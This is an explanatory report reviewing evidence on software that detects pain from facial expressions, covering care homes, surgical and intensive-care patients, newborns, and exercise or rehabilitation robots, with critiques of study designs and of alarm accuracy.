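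The 40% reduction in falls comes from only four services, according to the Care Inspectorate's *Digital social care* page. They were among five that completed the full nine months, and the regulator describes the services it worked with as extremely committed. Many others lacked the leadership, staff time or digital equipment to take part properly. Falls may have dropped because these homes were improving in other ways. Because no one had recorded pain before, any assessment tool, even a paper one, might have helped. The same page reports "47% increased BMI" (body mass index) without explaining the figure. It may mean that 47% of residents gained weight, since an average rise of that size is implausible.

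Edinburgh Napier University evaluated the pilot independently. *Care professionals' perceptions of the use of PainChek®* (Nyangu, Dunham and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 28 care-home staff who had used the app. Their answers can show how staff felt about it, but cannot establish that residents fell less often.

According to UKAuthority, staff in six care homes piloting PainChek in Bedfordshire, England, completed 152 assessments in three months and identified pain in 124 of them, or 82%. Within two months, four homes had together cut their use of pain medication by 55%. The local health authorities suggested that more accurate assessment might explain the fall. It could also mean that some residents got too little medication, since the app was finding pain in most assessments. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know which drugs staff stopped, for whom, and whether those residents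 were more comfortable afterwards.

The University of Hertfordshire evaluated the wider project, which also covered robotic pets. NIHR ARC East of England's *Evaluation of PainChek and Robopets in Bedfordshire, Luton, and Milton Keynes* describes a comparison of the same services before and after they adopted the technology, without a control group. The evaluators found good examples of staff using the technology routinely, but adoption varied between providers. Some providers did not commit to keeping it despite positive experiences, which raised doubts about what would happen when the funding ended.

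A stronger study would randomly assign homes to PainChek or a paper scale, with the same training and number of assessments. Researchers who did not know which homes used the app would then compare residents' comfort, medication and side effects. This would separate the effect of the software from the effect of asking staff to look for pain more often.

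## Hospital patients: surgery, intensive care and newborns

Hospital staff usually know why a patient might be in pain, such as from a wound, a tube or a needle. Most adults recovering from surgery can rate their own pain, but many intensive-care patients cannot do so for days, and newborns cannot do so at all.

### After surgery

A patient in a recovery room usually has an uncovered face and can answer questions, so researchers can compare the software with the patient's own rating. Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning model of facial expression outperforms models using analgesia nociception index*, recorded 155 facial expressions of patients who had just had stomach surgery. An anaesthesiologist noted each patient's rating from 0 to 10, the vital signs, and the analgesia nociception index, a score that a monitor calculates from small variations in the heart's rhythm. The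 models had to pick out patients who rated their pain at 7 or more:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Face | 0.93 |
| Face and vital signs | 0.84 |
| Heart-rhythm index, absolute value | 0.69 |
| Heart-rhythm index, relative value | 0.68 |

Facial expressions gave much better results than the index, but adding vital signs made the results worse. With enough data, a model learns to ignore inputs that don't help, so the drop suggests that 155 recordings were too few. The 0.93 may be unreliable for the same reason.

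Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of deep learning-based facial pain recognition model for postoperative pain assessment*, used 3,411 images of 503 patients after surgery. Their model recognised severe pain with an AUROC of 0.898 (confidence interval 0.877 to 0.917). They also photographed 51 volunteers simulating pain. The AUROC for severe pain on the combined images was 0.867, so adding the simulated expressions brought no clear gain.

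The 503 patients supplied about seven images each. Unless the researchers kept all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, the model could have recognised patients instead of pain. The study's summary also gives the 0.898 for a set called "CPD-train", so the figure may partly measure performance on images used in training. The summary mentions no test on patients from another source.

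*Artificial intelligence to evaluate postoperative pain based on facial expression recognition* (2022) used 2,810 pictures of 1,189 patients, taken before and after surgery, and labelled each with the patient's own pain rating from 0 to 10.

Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, tested a live system on 50 patients in an Iranian recovery room. The patients rated their pain five times in the first half-hour, and the physician who asked them could not see the software's score. Across all 250 measurements, the correlation between the software's scores and the patients' ratings was 0.74.

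Much of that correlation arises because the ratings fell over time. The average dropped from 6.12 one minute after arrival to 2.82 after 30 minutes, and any measure that falls over the same half-hour will correlate with the ratings. Judging by the published averages and spreads, a program that ignored the face and gave every patient the average rating for that minute would have a correlation of about 0.70. Among patients assessed at the same minute, the software's correlation with the ratings is about 0.5, working back from the paper's significance tests. That is a better guide to how well the software tells which patients are in more pain, and it is still higher than any average in Labus and colleagues' review.

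The system detected only 44% of severe pain, meaning ratings of 7 or more. One cause may be that it takes its neutral baseline from about five seconds of video at the start, when these patients' average pain was about 6. The system also raises the pain score by 15% when the face looks frightened and by 30% when it looks angry, so a patient who wakes up scared will get a higher score. The researchers excluded three patients who needed an opioid during the half-hour, although an alert would matter most for such patients.

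Tarkhan and colleagues also cite a model called EDi Pain, whose correlation was 0.63 on the shoulder archive and 0.22 on 931 patients in an emergency department.

The clearest comparison of reference standards comes from Heintz and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Development and Validation of Automated Nociception Recognition Using Computer Vision*. They filmed surgical patients at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco and trained one model to predict CPOT, the observational scale, and another to predict the patient's own rating. Both models returned only "pain" or "no pain":

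| Model and test group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CPOT model, 130 patients in the development group | 0.71 |
| CPOT model, 77 patients in the validation group | 0.91 |
| CPOT model, 25 people from the shoulder archive | 0.91 |
| CPOT model, 229 people from the Delaware Pain Database | 0.80 |
| Own-rating model | 0.58 |

The software could often match an observer's judgement, but it predicted patients' own reports only slightly better than chance. This is consistent with Park's result, because Park's model was designed to detect only severe pain, which shows on the face more often than mild pain.

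A rise from 0.71 in development to 0.91 in validation is unusual, since models normally do worse on new patients. HealthDay's *ASA* (2023), a news report on an earlier version of the study, says that version also had 77 patients and that the researchers divided the images at random. The same patients therefore probably appeared in both training and test sets, which may explain the rise. The two outside datasets avoid this problem, but the shoulder archive contains no CPOT scores, so "pain" there must come from some other label or from new scoring. Cascella and colleagues' review lists the study with 503 patients at several centres, which seems to be a mix-up with the Zhang study.

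In HealthITAnalytics' *AI Pain Recognition Tool Detects Pain Before, During and After Surgery*, Heintz calls the patient's rating "less accurate" than the observer-scored CPOT because emotions and behaviour influence it more. But emotion is part of pain by definition, and when the two scores disagree, the observer's is more likely to be wrong.

### Intensive care

A breathing tube, the tape that holds it or an oxygen mask can hide the nose and upper lip, which account for up to 5 of the 16 PSPI points. Sedatives and swollen tissue weaken the remaining facial movements, and muscle relaxants stop them. Sedated patients also keep their eyes closed most of the time, which adds a point even if they are not in pain.

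The observational scales have the same limitations. According to *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) in pediatric patients*, staff cannot use CPOT on anyone who is paralysed or heavily sedated. In studies of adults, its sensitivity ranged from 67% to 93% and its specificity from 46% to 90%. Still, such scales reflect the pain patients feel to some extent. *Interrater Agreement between Bedside and Video Raters Using the CPOT-Neuro* reports a correlation of 0.63 between scores on a version for patients with brain injuries and the patients' own ratings while staff turned them in bed.

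For *End-to-End Machine Learning Framework for Facial AU Detection in Intensive Care Units* (2022), Nerella, Khezeli and colleagues filmed 49 patients in surgical intensive care in Florida with a camera on a cart. Trained annotators looked for 12 facial movements in 76,388 frames. Only three were common enough to train a model on: parted lips, a dropped jaw and closed eyes. A sleeping patient can show all three, and only closed eyes count towards the PSPI pain score.

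The model detected these movements well in new patients, with F1 scores of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.85. The last score is less impressive than it looks, because the published results imply that the eyes were closed in more than half of the test frames. A program that always answered "closed" would score above 0.7. Nerella and colleagues also compared the movements with the patients' own pain ratings. No movement was specific to mild, moderate or severe pain, but a frame and its rating could be up to an hour apart, which would make any link harder to detect.

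Some developers try to detect pain from the part of the face that stays visible. Zarghami, Mafeld and colleagues (2022), in *Pain Detection in Masked Faces during Procedural Sedation*, filmed 14 sedated patients during radiology procedures in which a mask or medical device covered the lower face. A research nurse judged throughout whether each patient was in pain. The program cropped the picture to the area around the eyes and averaged its score over the previous second. On patients left out of training, its AUROC was 0.82.

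The same network trained only on the shoulder archive reached 0.64. In that archive closed eyes usually mean pain, but these patients had their eyes closed in most frames because of the sedative. The network raised too many false alarms, probably because it had learned to treat closed eyes as a sign of pain.

Training on both datasets, rather than on the sedated patients alone, lowered the AUROC across all patients' pooled frames to 0.70 but raised the average AUROC within a single patient from 0.88 to 0.95. The combined model ranked each patient's own frames well, but it gave some patients higher scores than others throughout, so no single threshold would suit them all. Staff might still use it to follow one patient over time if they could set a threshold for that person. The model trained on sedated patients alone did worst on three people who showed pain in very few frames, and a monitor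 needs to catch such rare episodes.

Yuan and colleagues (2024) designed a network to recognise pain in ventilated patients whose faces are partly hidden. Cascella and colleagues describe it as a convolutional network guided by action units. This guidance directs it to the parts of the face where pain movements occur, so it can rely on the brow and eyelids when tape covers the mouth. On public recordings and two new datasets, it outperformed other methods at detecting pain, classifying its severity into four levels and estimating a pain score. However, it cannot recover movements that tape hides or drugs suppress.

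A French pilot shows what happens when researchers leave a camera running at the bedside. Bellal, Lelandais and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration trial of an innovative medical device (NEVVA©)*, placed iPhones above the heads of 30 ventilated patients in Caen. The phone tracked 1,220 points on the face, and the software turned them into estimates of five of the six PSPI movements, leaving out closed eyes. Nurses scored the patients every hour on the Behavioral Pain Scale, which covers facial expression, the arms and how well the patient tolerates the ventilator. Over three days, most of the data fell away:

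| Stage | Hourly assessments |
|---|---|
| Planned | 1,440 |
| Completed by nurses | 1,006 |
| With any face data from the 20 minutes around the assessment | 637 |
| With at least 10 minutes of face data | 130 |

In the study by Bellal and colleagues, the system collected enough data for only one assessment in eight, so its monitoring is not yet continuous. They blame badly placed phones and dim rooms.

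In 22 of the 130 assessments, the nurse saw some sign of pain in the face. The best model used only brow movement. It had an AUROC of 0.792 and flagged 18 of these 22 assessments, but it also flagged 30 of the 108 others, so 18 of its 48 flags were correct. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the best score in the same test. The model needed the full 20 minutes around each assessment, half of them after the nurse's visit, so it could not have warned anyone as pain began.

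The pilot used the nurse's score for the face alone as the label, so it tested whether the phone's reading of the expression matched the nurse's. It could have tested more, because although the patients began in deep sedation, half of them were awake and communicating two days later, and staff could have asked them about their pain. The researchers excluded patients on muscle relaxants.

Software can also predict nurses' pain scores without a camera. *Semi-automated tracking of pain in critical care patients using artificial intelligence* reports an AUROC of up to 0.853 for predicting CPOT scores from vital signs and other data. Vital signs are convenient to use because these patients are already attached to monitors, but Bellal and colleagues note that they are too unspecific for pain assessment in adult intensive care. They also change with infection, bleeding and the drugs that support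 blood pressure.

*Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes a project at the University of Virginia in which the researcher Cori Espelien uses software to measure facial muscle activity from video and relates the measurements to pain. The idea came from videos from a laboratory that studies injuries. Espelien hopes to help infants, people with dementia and patients with breathing tubes, and plans to test the model in clinics. The article gives no accuracy figures. In a demonstration, a person plunges a hand into ice water, but that person can move their face freely, unlike a patient with a breathing tube.

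### Newborns

A newborn cannot rate its pain or remember it later, so researchers can never check a pain label against the baby's own account. They have to base the label on either an observer's judgement or the procedure the baby underwent. Bellal and colleagues list the signs that studies of infants rely on: lowered brows, narrowed eyes, a deeper fold between nose and mouth, and a quivering chin.

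Most signs of pain in newborns also appear when a baby cries from hunger, cold or a change of position. A nurse separates the causes by trying something, such as feeding or holding the baby, and watching whether the crying stops. A short video does not include such a test. Some babies in pain hardly react at all, for example when surgery has exhausted them.

The iCOPEvid video collection partly addresses this problem by including mild disturbances as well as pain. The researchers filmed 49 newborns, aged 34 to 70 hours, during a heel prick, which they labelled "pain", and three events they labelled "no pain": rubbing the heel, moving the baby to another crib, and a puff of air that made the baby squeeze its eyes shut. They also filmed the rests in between, but did not include hunger as a condition.

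*Exploring Remote Photoplethysmography for Neonatal Pain Detection from Facial Videos* used 175 of these 20-second videos to look for pain in the pulse instead of the expression. Its program works in five steps:

1. It cuts the video into five clips of 120 frames.
2. It divides the forehead into small squares and averages the colour of each square in every frame.
3. It keeps only colour changes that repeat 100 to 175 times a minute, the range of a newborn's heartbeat.
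4. It picks the 15 steadiest squares, because a wrinkling forehead changes colour for other reasons, and extracts one pulse signal from them.
5. It passes the cleanest of the five pulse signals to a classifier, which answers "pain" or "no pain".

The program was right for 16 of 17 test videos (94.12%), while always answering "no pain" would have been right for 12. Its accuracy was sensitive to small changes in the settings, falling to the same 12 with 20 squares instead of 15. The best settings appear to have been chosen for their scores on these same few videos.

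A second test, in which the program trained on all babies but one, is more convincing. Across 160 videos of 34 babies, it was right 91.96% of the time, compared with 79% for always answering "no pain". The blue part of the colour signal worked best, whereas studies of adults usually use green. The paper suggests that this is because newborns have thinner skin. A program that analysed only the sound got 15 of the 17 test videos right. Combining sound and pulse did better than either alone, but with 17 videos, the improvement was probably only one more correct answer.

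This result shows that the program can tell a heel prick from handling, but not that it can tell a heel prick from hunger, because a hungry, crying baby also has a fast heartbeat. Staff always know when they have pricked a heel. They need help recognising pain that has no obvious starting moment, such as pain in the hours after an operation or during days on a ventilator, and these videos contain none of it.

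Face-based results for infants look similar. A version of PainChek for infants was about 91% accurate at immunisations, according to *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment*, but there too staff know from the injection when to expect pain. Infant datasets are also small, and *AuE-IPA*, which describes another such method, warns that models trained on them tend to overfit. Barua and colleagues describe one early study in which all 26 babies were white.

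### Where the face helps, and whether patients gain

Asking an awake patient about their pain after surgery is quicker and more accurate than filming them. A camera could still be useful between a nurse's visits or while the patient is drowsy, if it only prompts someone to come and ask. Staff could not take a low score as reassurance, given the 44% sensitivity for severe pain.

In intensive care, facial expressions are most useful as sedation wears off, when the patient can frown but not yet answer questions. A new brow movement is then a good reason for a nurse to check for pain. The software should give no score for a patient on muscle relaxants. In a busy newborn ward, software might direct a nurse's attention to a grimacing baby, but the nurse still has to find out the cause.

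These studies measured agreement with a rating, a scale or a procedure, not whether patients ended up better off. Dabbagh and Madadi (2026) argue in *Comment on*, a letter about the Iranian study, that matching existing pain measures is not enough to evaluate such a system. Some indirect evidence supports more frequent assessment. *Strategies for a Rational Use of Opioids in Critical Care Settings* reports that routine checks of pain and sedation are associated with better outcomes in intensive care, but units that check regularly may also give better care in other ways.

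Researchers have already tested whether a different kind of monitor benefits patients. *Intraoperative use of the machine learning-derived nociception level monitor* (van der Wal, Meijer and colleagues, 2023) pooled two randomised trials in which anaesthetists chose opioid doses during surgery using an index of nociception derived from bodily signals, not from the face. In the recovery room, these patients had pain scores 1.5 points lower on a 0 to 10 scale than patients given standard care (confidence interval 0.8 to 2.2), and the share in severe pain was 70% lower. Bellal and colleagues propose trials of their own device, with time on the ventilator and length of stay as outcomes.

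## Exercise and rehabilitation: telling pain from effort

Physiotherapy patients are easier to film than patients in intensive care. They are awake, nothing covers their faces, and most of them can talk. But people straining against a heavy weight lower their brows, screw up their eyes and bare their teeth, which are much the same movements that software uses to detect pain.

### How effort changes the face

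In *The face of effort*, de Morree and Marcora (2010) recorded the electrical activity of the frowning muscles in 20 men doing leg extensions at four workloads. All the men then repeated the extensions, ten of them after another exercise that tired their legs. Both frowning and the men's ratings of their own effort increased with workload and with fatigue.

Cycling gave a less clear result. De Morree and Marcora (2012), in *Frowning muscle activity and perception of effort during constant-workload cycling*, had 20 recreational athletes ride at about 63% or 80% of their peak power. Both groups rode to exhaustion, but frowning increased during the ride only in the 80% group.

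Effort also pulls the corners of the mouth, as a smile does. For *Identification of muscle fatigue by tracking facial expressions* (2018), Uchida, Carvalho and colleagues filmed 11 trained men doing arm curls until their muscles failed. Five researchers graded the pull of the lip corners (AU12) from 0 to 5. When the men used half the heaviest weight they could lift once, the average grade rose from 1.1 on the first repetition to 4.6 on the last. With 85% of that weight, it rose from 1.5 to 4.4. Some of the men appeared to be smiling at the moment of greatest effort.

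The broadest measurements come from Timme and Brand (2020), in *Affect and exertion during incremental physical exercise*. They analysed 113 sports students on exercise bikes, whose resistance rose by 25 watts every two minutes until the rider gave up. At each stage the riders rated their exertion on the Borg scale, which runs here from 6 (none) to 20 (maximal). Software measured how much of the time each of 20 facial movements was present. All six movements in the PSPI formula became more frequent as exertion rose. The table gives the correlations within riders, and an example of how a coder might grade a man lifting a weight near his limit without pain:

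| Movement | Correlation with exertion | Lifter's grade | Points in PSPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered brows (AU4) | 0.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Raised cheeks (AU6) | 0.21 | 2 | 0 |
| Tightened eyelids (AU7) | 0.26 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrinkled nose (AU9) | 0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| Raised upper lip (AU10) | 0.27 | 2 | 2 |
| Closed eyes (AU43) | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

The lifter's PSPI is 8 out of 16. Fewer than 1% of the frames in the shoulder archive score 7 or more, so by this measure he appears to be in more pain than patients with injured shoulders usually do. Milder effort could also set off an alarm, because lowering the brows at intensity 1 and tightening the eyelids at intensity 2 gives a score of 3, the lowest that Dai and colleagues counted as pain.

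The correlations in the table are modest, so many people will not grimace like this lifter. The movements most closely tied to exertion were an open mouth (0.70) and a dropped jaw (0.51), which Timme and Brand attribute to heavier breathing. PSPI ignores the mouth, so these movements don't raise its score, but other pain measures do include the mouth. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* lists parted lips, a dropped jaw and pulled lip corners among the movements that later research has linked to pain. PainChek counts parted lips and pulled lip corners. If the lifter showed both, along with the six movements in the table, and the app detected them all, he would get 8 points for his face alone, enough for "mild pain". The app is for people with dementia, but a resident who struggles out of a chair is also exerting herself, and carers can do the assessment just after she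 has moved.

Wrinkling the nose may be a sign of displeasure rather than effort, whether or not the person is in pain. After allowing for exertion, Timme and Brand found that it explained 15.5% of the variation in how good or bad a rider felt, more than any other facial movement. Kunz and colleagues linked it to the unpleasantness of pain.

Concentration can produce a frown too. *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening*, a paper on hearing-aid users, cites experiments in which frowning-muscle activity rose gradually during demanding visual tasks that involved no exercise. A stroke patient trying to open a weak hand may frown from concentration.

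A frown of effort and a frown of pain both differ from the resting face, so comparing the face with a picture of the same person at rest does not tell them apart. A better comparison would be with the person's face when they do the same exercise on a day without pain or with the other arm.

None of these four exercise studies was designed to measure pain, so some of the extra movement may have come from the ordinary discomfort of hard exercise, such as burning muscles. That hardly helps the software, because a therapist would not normally stop a session for this discomfort.

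### People with back pain doing exercises

Aung, Kaltwang and colleagues describe EmoPain, a collection of recordings made for this setting, in *The Automatic Detection of Chronic Pain-Related Expression*. The 22 participants, 15 of them women, had had low back pain for more than six months and were about 50 years old on average. They stood on one leg, reached forward, got up from a bench, touched their toes and walked, and also sat and stood still. They then did a harder version, carrying weights for some exercises. Eight cameras filmed them while motion sensors tracked their bodies and electrodes measured activity in their back muscles.

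Eight people with no particular experience of rating pain watched the faces and pushed a joystick further forward the more pain they thought they saw. The researchers counted any push beyond 2% of the joystick's range as pain. Even after correction for each rater's reaction time, the raters hardly agreed on whether a frame showed pain at all. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

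The researchers then discarded every frame in which only one or two of the eight observers saw pain, which raised the agreement to 0.39. For the average patient, this removed about 43% of the frames, leaving 7% labelled as pain and 50% as no pain. The observers therefore disagreed about whether the face showed pain for a large part of the time during ordinary exercises.

Two physiotherapists and two psychologists separately marked when the patients protected their backs. They looked for six kinds of behaviour: stiff or guarded movement, hesitation, leaning on something for support, sudden extra movements, limping, and rubbing the sore part. The researchers counted a frame as protective if at least two of the four had marked it.

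By that count, 127,567 of the 585,487 frames (21.8%) showed protective behaviour. The published paper gives 11.4%, but that does not fit its own frame counts. Facial pain appeared in 50,071 frames (8.6%). The two overlapped only in part:

| | Protective frames | Frames with facial pain |
|---|---|---|
| The other sign in the same frame | 17.8% | 45.3% |
| The other sign in an overlapping episode, but not in that frame | 31.3% | 23.9% |
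| No connection with the other sign | 50.9% | 30.8% |

Protective behaviour appeared in about 22% of all frames but in twice that share of the frames with facial pain, so the two signs are related. Even so, a camera that recorded only the face would miss more than four in five of the protective frames. Aung and colleagues noticed that patients often began to guard their backs early in an exercise, while their faces changed only at certain moments or after the exercise had finished. People also guard when they expect pain, so a protective movement with a calm face does not prove that the patient was in pain at that moment.

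The researchers trained a classifier on the faces of all but one patient and tested it on the one left out. Across 17 patients, the best version, which used only the positions of facial landmarks, had an AUROC of 0.658. Versions that analysed the skin's texture, which should pick up finer wrinkles, did slightly worse. Aung and colleagues suspect that head turns, changing light, smiles and speech made these versions less accurate. Years of pain may also have muted the patients' expressions. Real use would be harder, because the test left out frames on which the raters disagreed and those in which the landmark program failed badly.

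The body may be a better guide to pain than the face. A model that used posture, speed of movement and back-muscle activity predicted how much patients guarded their backs when they bent down, stood on one leg, or stood up at a time they chose. The correlations were above 0.5 for all three movements.

EmoPain also contains recordings of 28 people without back pain doing the same exercises. These could show whether software mistakes effort for pain, but the published test of the face classifier used only the patients' recordings.

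### Holding the effort constant

In *The Face of Low Back Pain*, Parolini, Pires and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating pain from effort. They injected salt water into the lower backs of 30 healthy adults, 22 men and 8 women, on two visits seven days apart. The volunteers received a painful 6% salt solution and a 0.9% placebo, about as salty as the body's own fluids, in random order. They lay face down and held a back extension for 20 seconds at 20% of their maximum force. Since the task was always the same, any difference in their faces should come mostly from the pain.

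Their software does not look for a pain expression. It learns what the person's face looks like during the preparation phase and then measures how far each later frame differs from it:

1. It finds the face, divides it into 72 rectangles and drops the outer columns, leaving 54.
2. It compares the brightness of each pixel with that of its eight neighbours, which gives a code for the local pattern.
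3. It counts how often 30 groups of codes occur in each rectangle, so that 1,620 numbers describe the face.
4. It subtracts the person's average from these numbers, ignores the signs, and averages the differences.

The software's scores differed between the painful, placebo and injection-free conditions (p < 0.001). The reported effect size was 0.588 standard deviations, which is moderate. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen face in pain would score higher than one without pain about two times in three, so the software cannot reliably tell whether a particular person is in pain.

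The placebo also changed the volunteers' facial expressions, perhaps because the injection hurt a little. Men rated the pain 1.68 out of 10 and women 1.25. Effort was not perfectly constant either. Pain made the volunteers' force less steady, and they may have had to try harder to hold the same load.

The software scored pain-free faces similarly on the two recording days, a week apart, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.68 to 0.97). This does not establish how repeatable its scores are for faces in pain.

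Men rated the painful injection at 5.12 out of 10 on average and women at 3.75, but their faces did not differ significantly. The ratings reverse the usual pattern. The result partly resembles the heat experiments that Schneider and colleagues pooled, in which women showed more on their faces than men for the same pain rating. With only eight women, the study is too small to settle either point.

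Parolini and colleagues warn that their program measures any change of expression, including laughter, and should therefore be used only in controlled situations. Their volunteers kept silent and looked at a screen straight ahead. The program took almost a second per frame on their test computer, so 20 seconds of their 60-frame-per-second video would take about 19 minutes to process. It is a laboratory measure for now, but the researchers suggest that a faster version could help therapists adjust exercise intensity.

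### Predicting exhaustion

Some developers want to measure effort itself, so that a coaching program can encourage people who are tiring. Kreis, Aguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Perceived Exhaustion in Rehabilitation Exercises Using Facial Action Units*, filmed 60 healthy people aged 18 to 30 repeatedly standing up from a chair and sitting down as fast as they could for two minutes. Every 30 seconds the volunteers rated their exertion from 0 to 10. The researchers used OpenFace to measure 17 facial action units and trained models to predict the ratings from them.

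Each volunteer gave at most four ratings, so the researchers drew a straight line through them and used it to label every frame. Neighbouring frames therefore had nearly identical faces and labels, which is when leakage does the most damage. The table shows how the performance of their decision-tree model changed when they stopped putting frames of the same person in both the training and test sets. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for one that does worse than that.

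| People in the test | R² | Average error, on the scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| New to the model | −0.28 | 2.3 |

For new people, the model did worse than guessing the average rating every time, even though the researchers had first removed volunteers who smiled or did not look tired. Some of the 60 volunteers kept a neutral face throughout, and others grinned, probably because the situation was strange to them.

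Kreis and colleagues propose retraining the model on each user after a few sessions. That may work, but the user would have to keep rating exertion in the meantime, and the model would have to work for a new exercise or in a new room. Their program also processed only 4.5 frames a second, and they wanted 25.

A coach like this could do harm if it mistook pain for tiredness. The researchers want it to encourage people who are exhausted, so it might tell a patient grimacing over a torn muscle that she is doing well and should keep going. The experiment's safety limits did not depend on facial expression. The test ended early if a volunteer rated the exertion at 10 or if their heart rate passed 90% of the estimated maximum for their age.

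### Robots that respond to expressions

Rehabilitation robots move a patient's arm or leg, or push against it, so that the patient can repeat an exercise many times without a therapist doing the lifting. *Facial Expressions as a Modality for Fatigue detection in Robot based Rehabilitation* (Ramesh Babu, Cloud and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that adjusts how hard it pushes based on camera images of the patient's face. A neural network with no category for pain sorts each image into positive, neutral or negative emotion, where negative means sadness, anger, disgust or frustration. The robot lowers its force after a negative reading and raises it after a positive or neutral one.

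This rule is riskier than it looks, because several of the faces that raise the force could belong to someone in trouble:

| Face | Probable reading | Robot's force | What may be happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimace | Negative | Falls | Pain, or useful effort |
| Still face | Neutral | Rises | Comfort, or pain that does not show |
| Pulled lip corners | Positive | Rises | Enjoyment, or muscles close to failing |

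The second row matters most. About 10% of the shoulder patients kept a still face while a physiotherapist moved the sore arm, and a stroke can paralyse part of the face. If a stroke patient, one of the main users of these robots, cannot grimace, the robot detects a neutral expression and pushes harder, then increases the force again at the next neutral reading. The third row is based on the arm-curl experiment, in which the lip corners moved most on the last repetition before the muscles gave out.

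The poster's summary describes an assessment of the classifier's accuracy and a survey of users. Neither would show whether the robot eases off when a patient is in pain.

Refat (2024), in *Facial Expression Driven Medical Rehabilitation Robot*, uses a similar classifier to control a prototype robot for stroke patients. Refat trained it on JAFFE, a set of posed expressions by Japanese women, and FER2013, a large set of face pictures from the web. It correctly classified 97.01% of the JAFFE pictures and 87% of the FER2013 pictures. These figures measure how well it recognises emotions such as happiness and anger, not pain, and are little guide to how well it would read the face of an older man with a drooping mouth who is trying to lift his arm. Refat does not specify in the summary how the robot moves in response to each emotion, and leaves tests with an arm-rehabilitation system to future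 work.

Coaching programs that react to facial expressions of pain are at an even earlier stage. Aung and colleagues recorded the EmoPain dataset to make them possible, and Kreis and colleagues describe a coach they have not yet built. The evidence in both cases is about recognising expressions, and nobody has compared the recovery of patients who exercised with and without such a coach.

### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

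A system that mistakes effort for pain will interrupt exercise that is helping the patient. This harms people with chronic back pain. According to Aung and colleagues, activity protects them against weakness and stiffness, slows the spread of pain and builds confidence, while people who avoid movement tend to overuse other parts of the body. Well-meant help from others can also discourage activity and draw attention to the pain. A robot that eases off at every grimace might have the same effect several times a session.

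Correctly detecting pain is not always a reason to stop the exercise. Physiotherapists with psychological training use the behaviour of patients with chronic pain to decide when to encourage them, suggest a breathing exercise, or break a frightening movement into smaller steps. But if a patient with a recently repaired tendon grimaces in the same way, the exercise may have to end. The right response depends on the diagnosis, which the camera does not capture.

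The opposite error is to carry on through an injury. Effort can hide the signs, because the lifter in the example already has a PSPI of 8 before he is injured. If a muscle then tears and his brow-lowering score rises from 2 to 4, his PSPI rises to 10, but a heavier weight could have the same effect. Chest pain is more dangerous because it can be a sign of heart trouble, and anyone who feels it during exercise should stop, whatever their face shows. A low pain score could persuade them, or a relative watching the screen, that nothing is wrong.

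For some injuries, any pain signal would come too late. Wilk, Falkowski and Osiak (2023), in *The Overview of Challenges in Detecting Patients' Hazards*, reviewed safety systems for robots that patients use at home. They conclude that pain-based methods could help with strains and bruises, because discomfort usually comes before them. Preventing fractures, muscle tears and ruptured ligaments or tendons requires a system that acts before the injury, based on the forces and positions that the robot measures. Patients who have lost sensation in a limb feel no warning pain there, so their faces cannot show it.

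### Asking during exercise

Nearly all the people in these studies reported how they felt. The back-pain patients rated their pain and anxiety after each exercise. The cyclists, close to exhaustion, gave two ratings every two minutes, and the volunteers on the chairs gave one every 30 seconds. *Aerobic physical exercise versus dual-task cognitive walking in cognitive rehabilitation* reports that people who have had a stroke can also rate their exertion accurately, however severe their movement problems.

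These ratings are somewhat related to muscle fatigue. Zhao, Nishioka and Okada (2022), in *Validity of using perceived exertion to assess muscle fatigue during resistance exercises*, had 15 healthy men do low, medium and high amounts of arm and leg exercise. Both the men's effort ratings and an electrical measure of muscle fatigue differed between the three amounts. Both changed throughout the arm exercise, but during the leg exercise the electrical measure rose only at the end.

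Timme and Brand point out that rating a feeling while exercising splits a person's attention, and that putting the feeling into words can change it. Kreis and colleagues cite critics who find that effort ratings do not always match physiological measurements. A camera does not interrupt the exercise, but people may behave differently if they know it is filming them.

Asking patients to rate their effort and pain separately can distinguish the two. A patient who rates her effort at 8 and her pain at 1 can carry on, while one who rates her effort at 3 and her pain at 7 needs attention, though a camera might record the same lowered brows in both. Patients can also say where it hurts, which is especially important if the pain is in the chest.

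A program at home can show the same two questions on a screen or ask them aloud. Developers could also use the camera to trigger the questions when a patient grimaces, instead of changing the force. The program should still ask at regular intervals, because some patients in pain will never grimace. A stop button within reach lets the patient stop between questions.

Some patients cannot use any of this, for example because a stroke has damaged both their speech and their movement. Wilk and colleagues recommend that the robot measure the patient's range of motion before the exercises and stay within it. The patient has to feel where the limit is for this to work, so for patients without sensation, the robot has to rely on a model of the loads on the limb.

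## What happens when a pain score triggers an action

A rehabilitation robot may ease off when it detects a grimace, and a nurse may fetch a painkiller after seeing a pain score on a phone. Both rely on scores that are sometimes wrong. The number of mistakes depends on the software and on how many of the people it scores are in pain.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, which is better than most video models achieve on unfamiliar faces. If it scores 100 people, 10 of whom are in pain, it flags 8 of the 10 and misses 2. It also flags 20% of the 90 people without pain, which is 18 people. Staff get 26 alarms, of which 8 (31%) are correct.

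The same software gives very different results in places where pain is rarer or more common:

| People in pain, out of 100 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Pain missed | Share of unflagged people who are in pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% | 2 | 3% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 | 20% |

In a dayroom where few people are in pain, about five out of six alarms are false. In a recovery room where half the patients are in pain, most alarms are correct, but one in five patients who don't trigger an alarm is in pain. A low score is therefore less reassuring in settings where pain is common.

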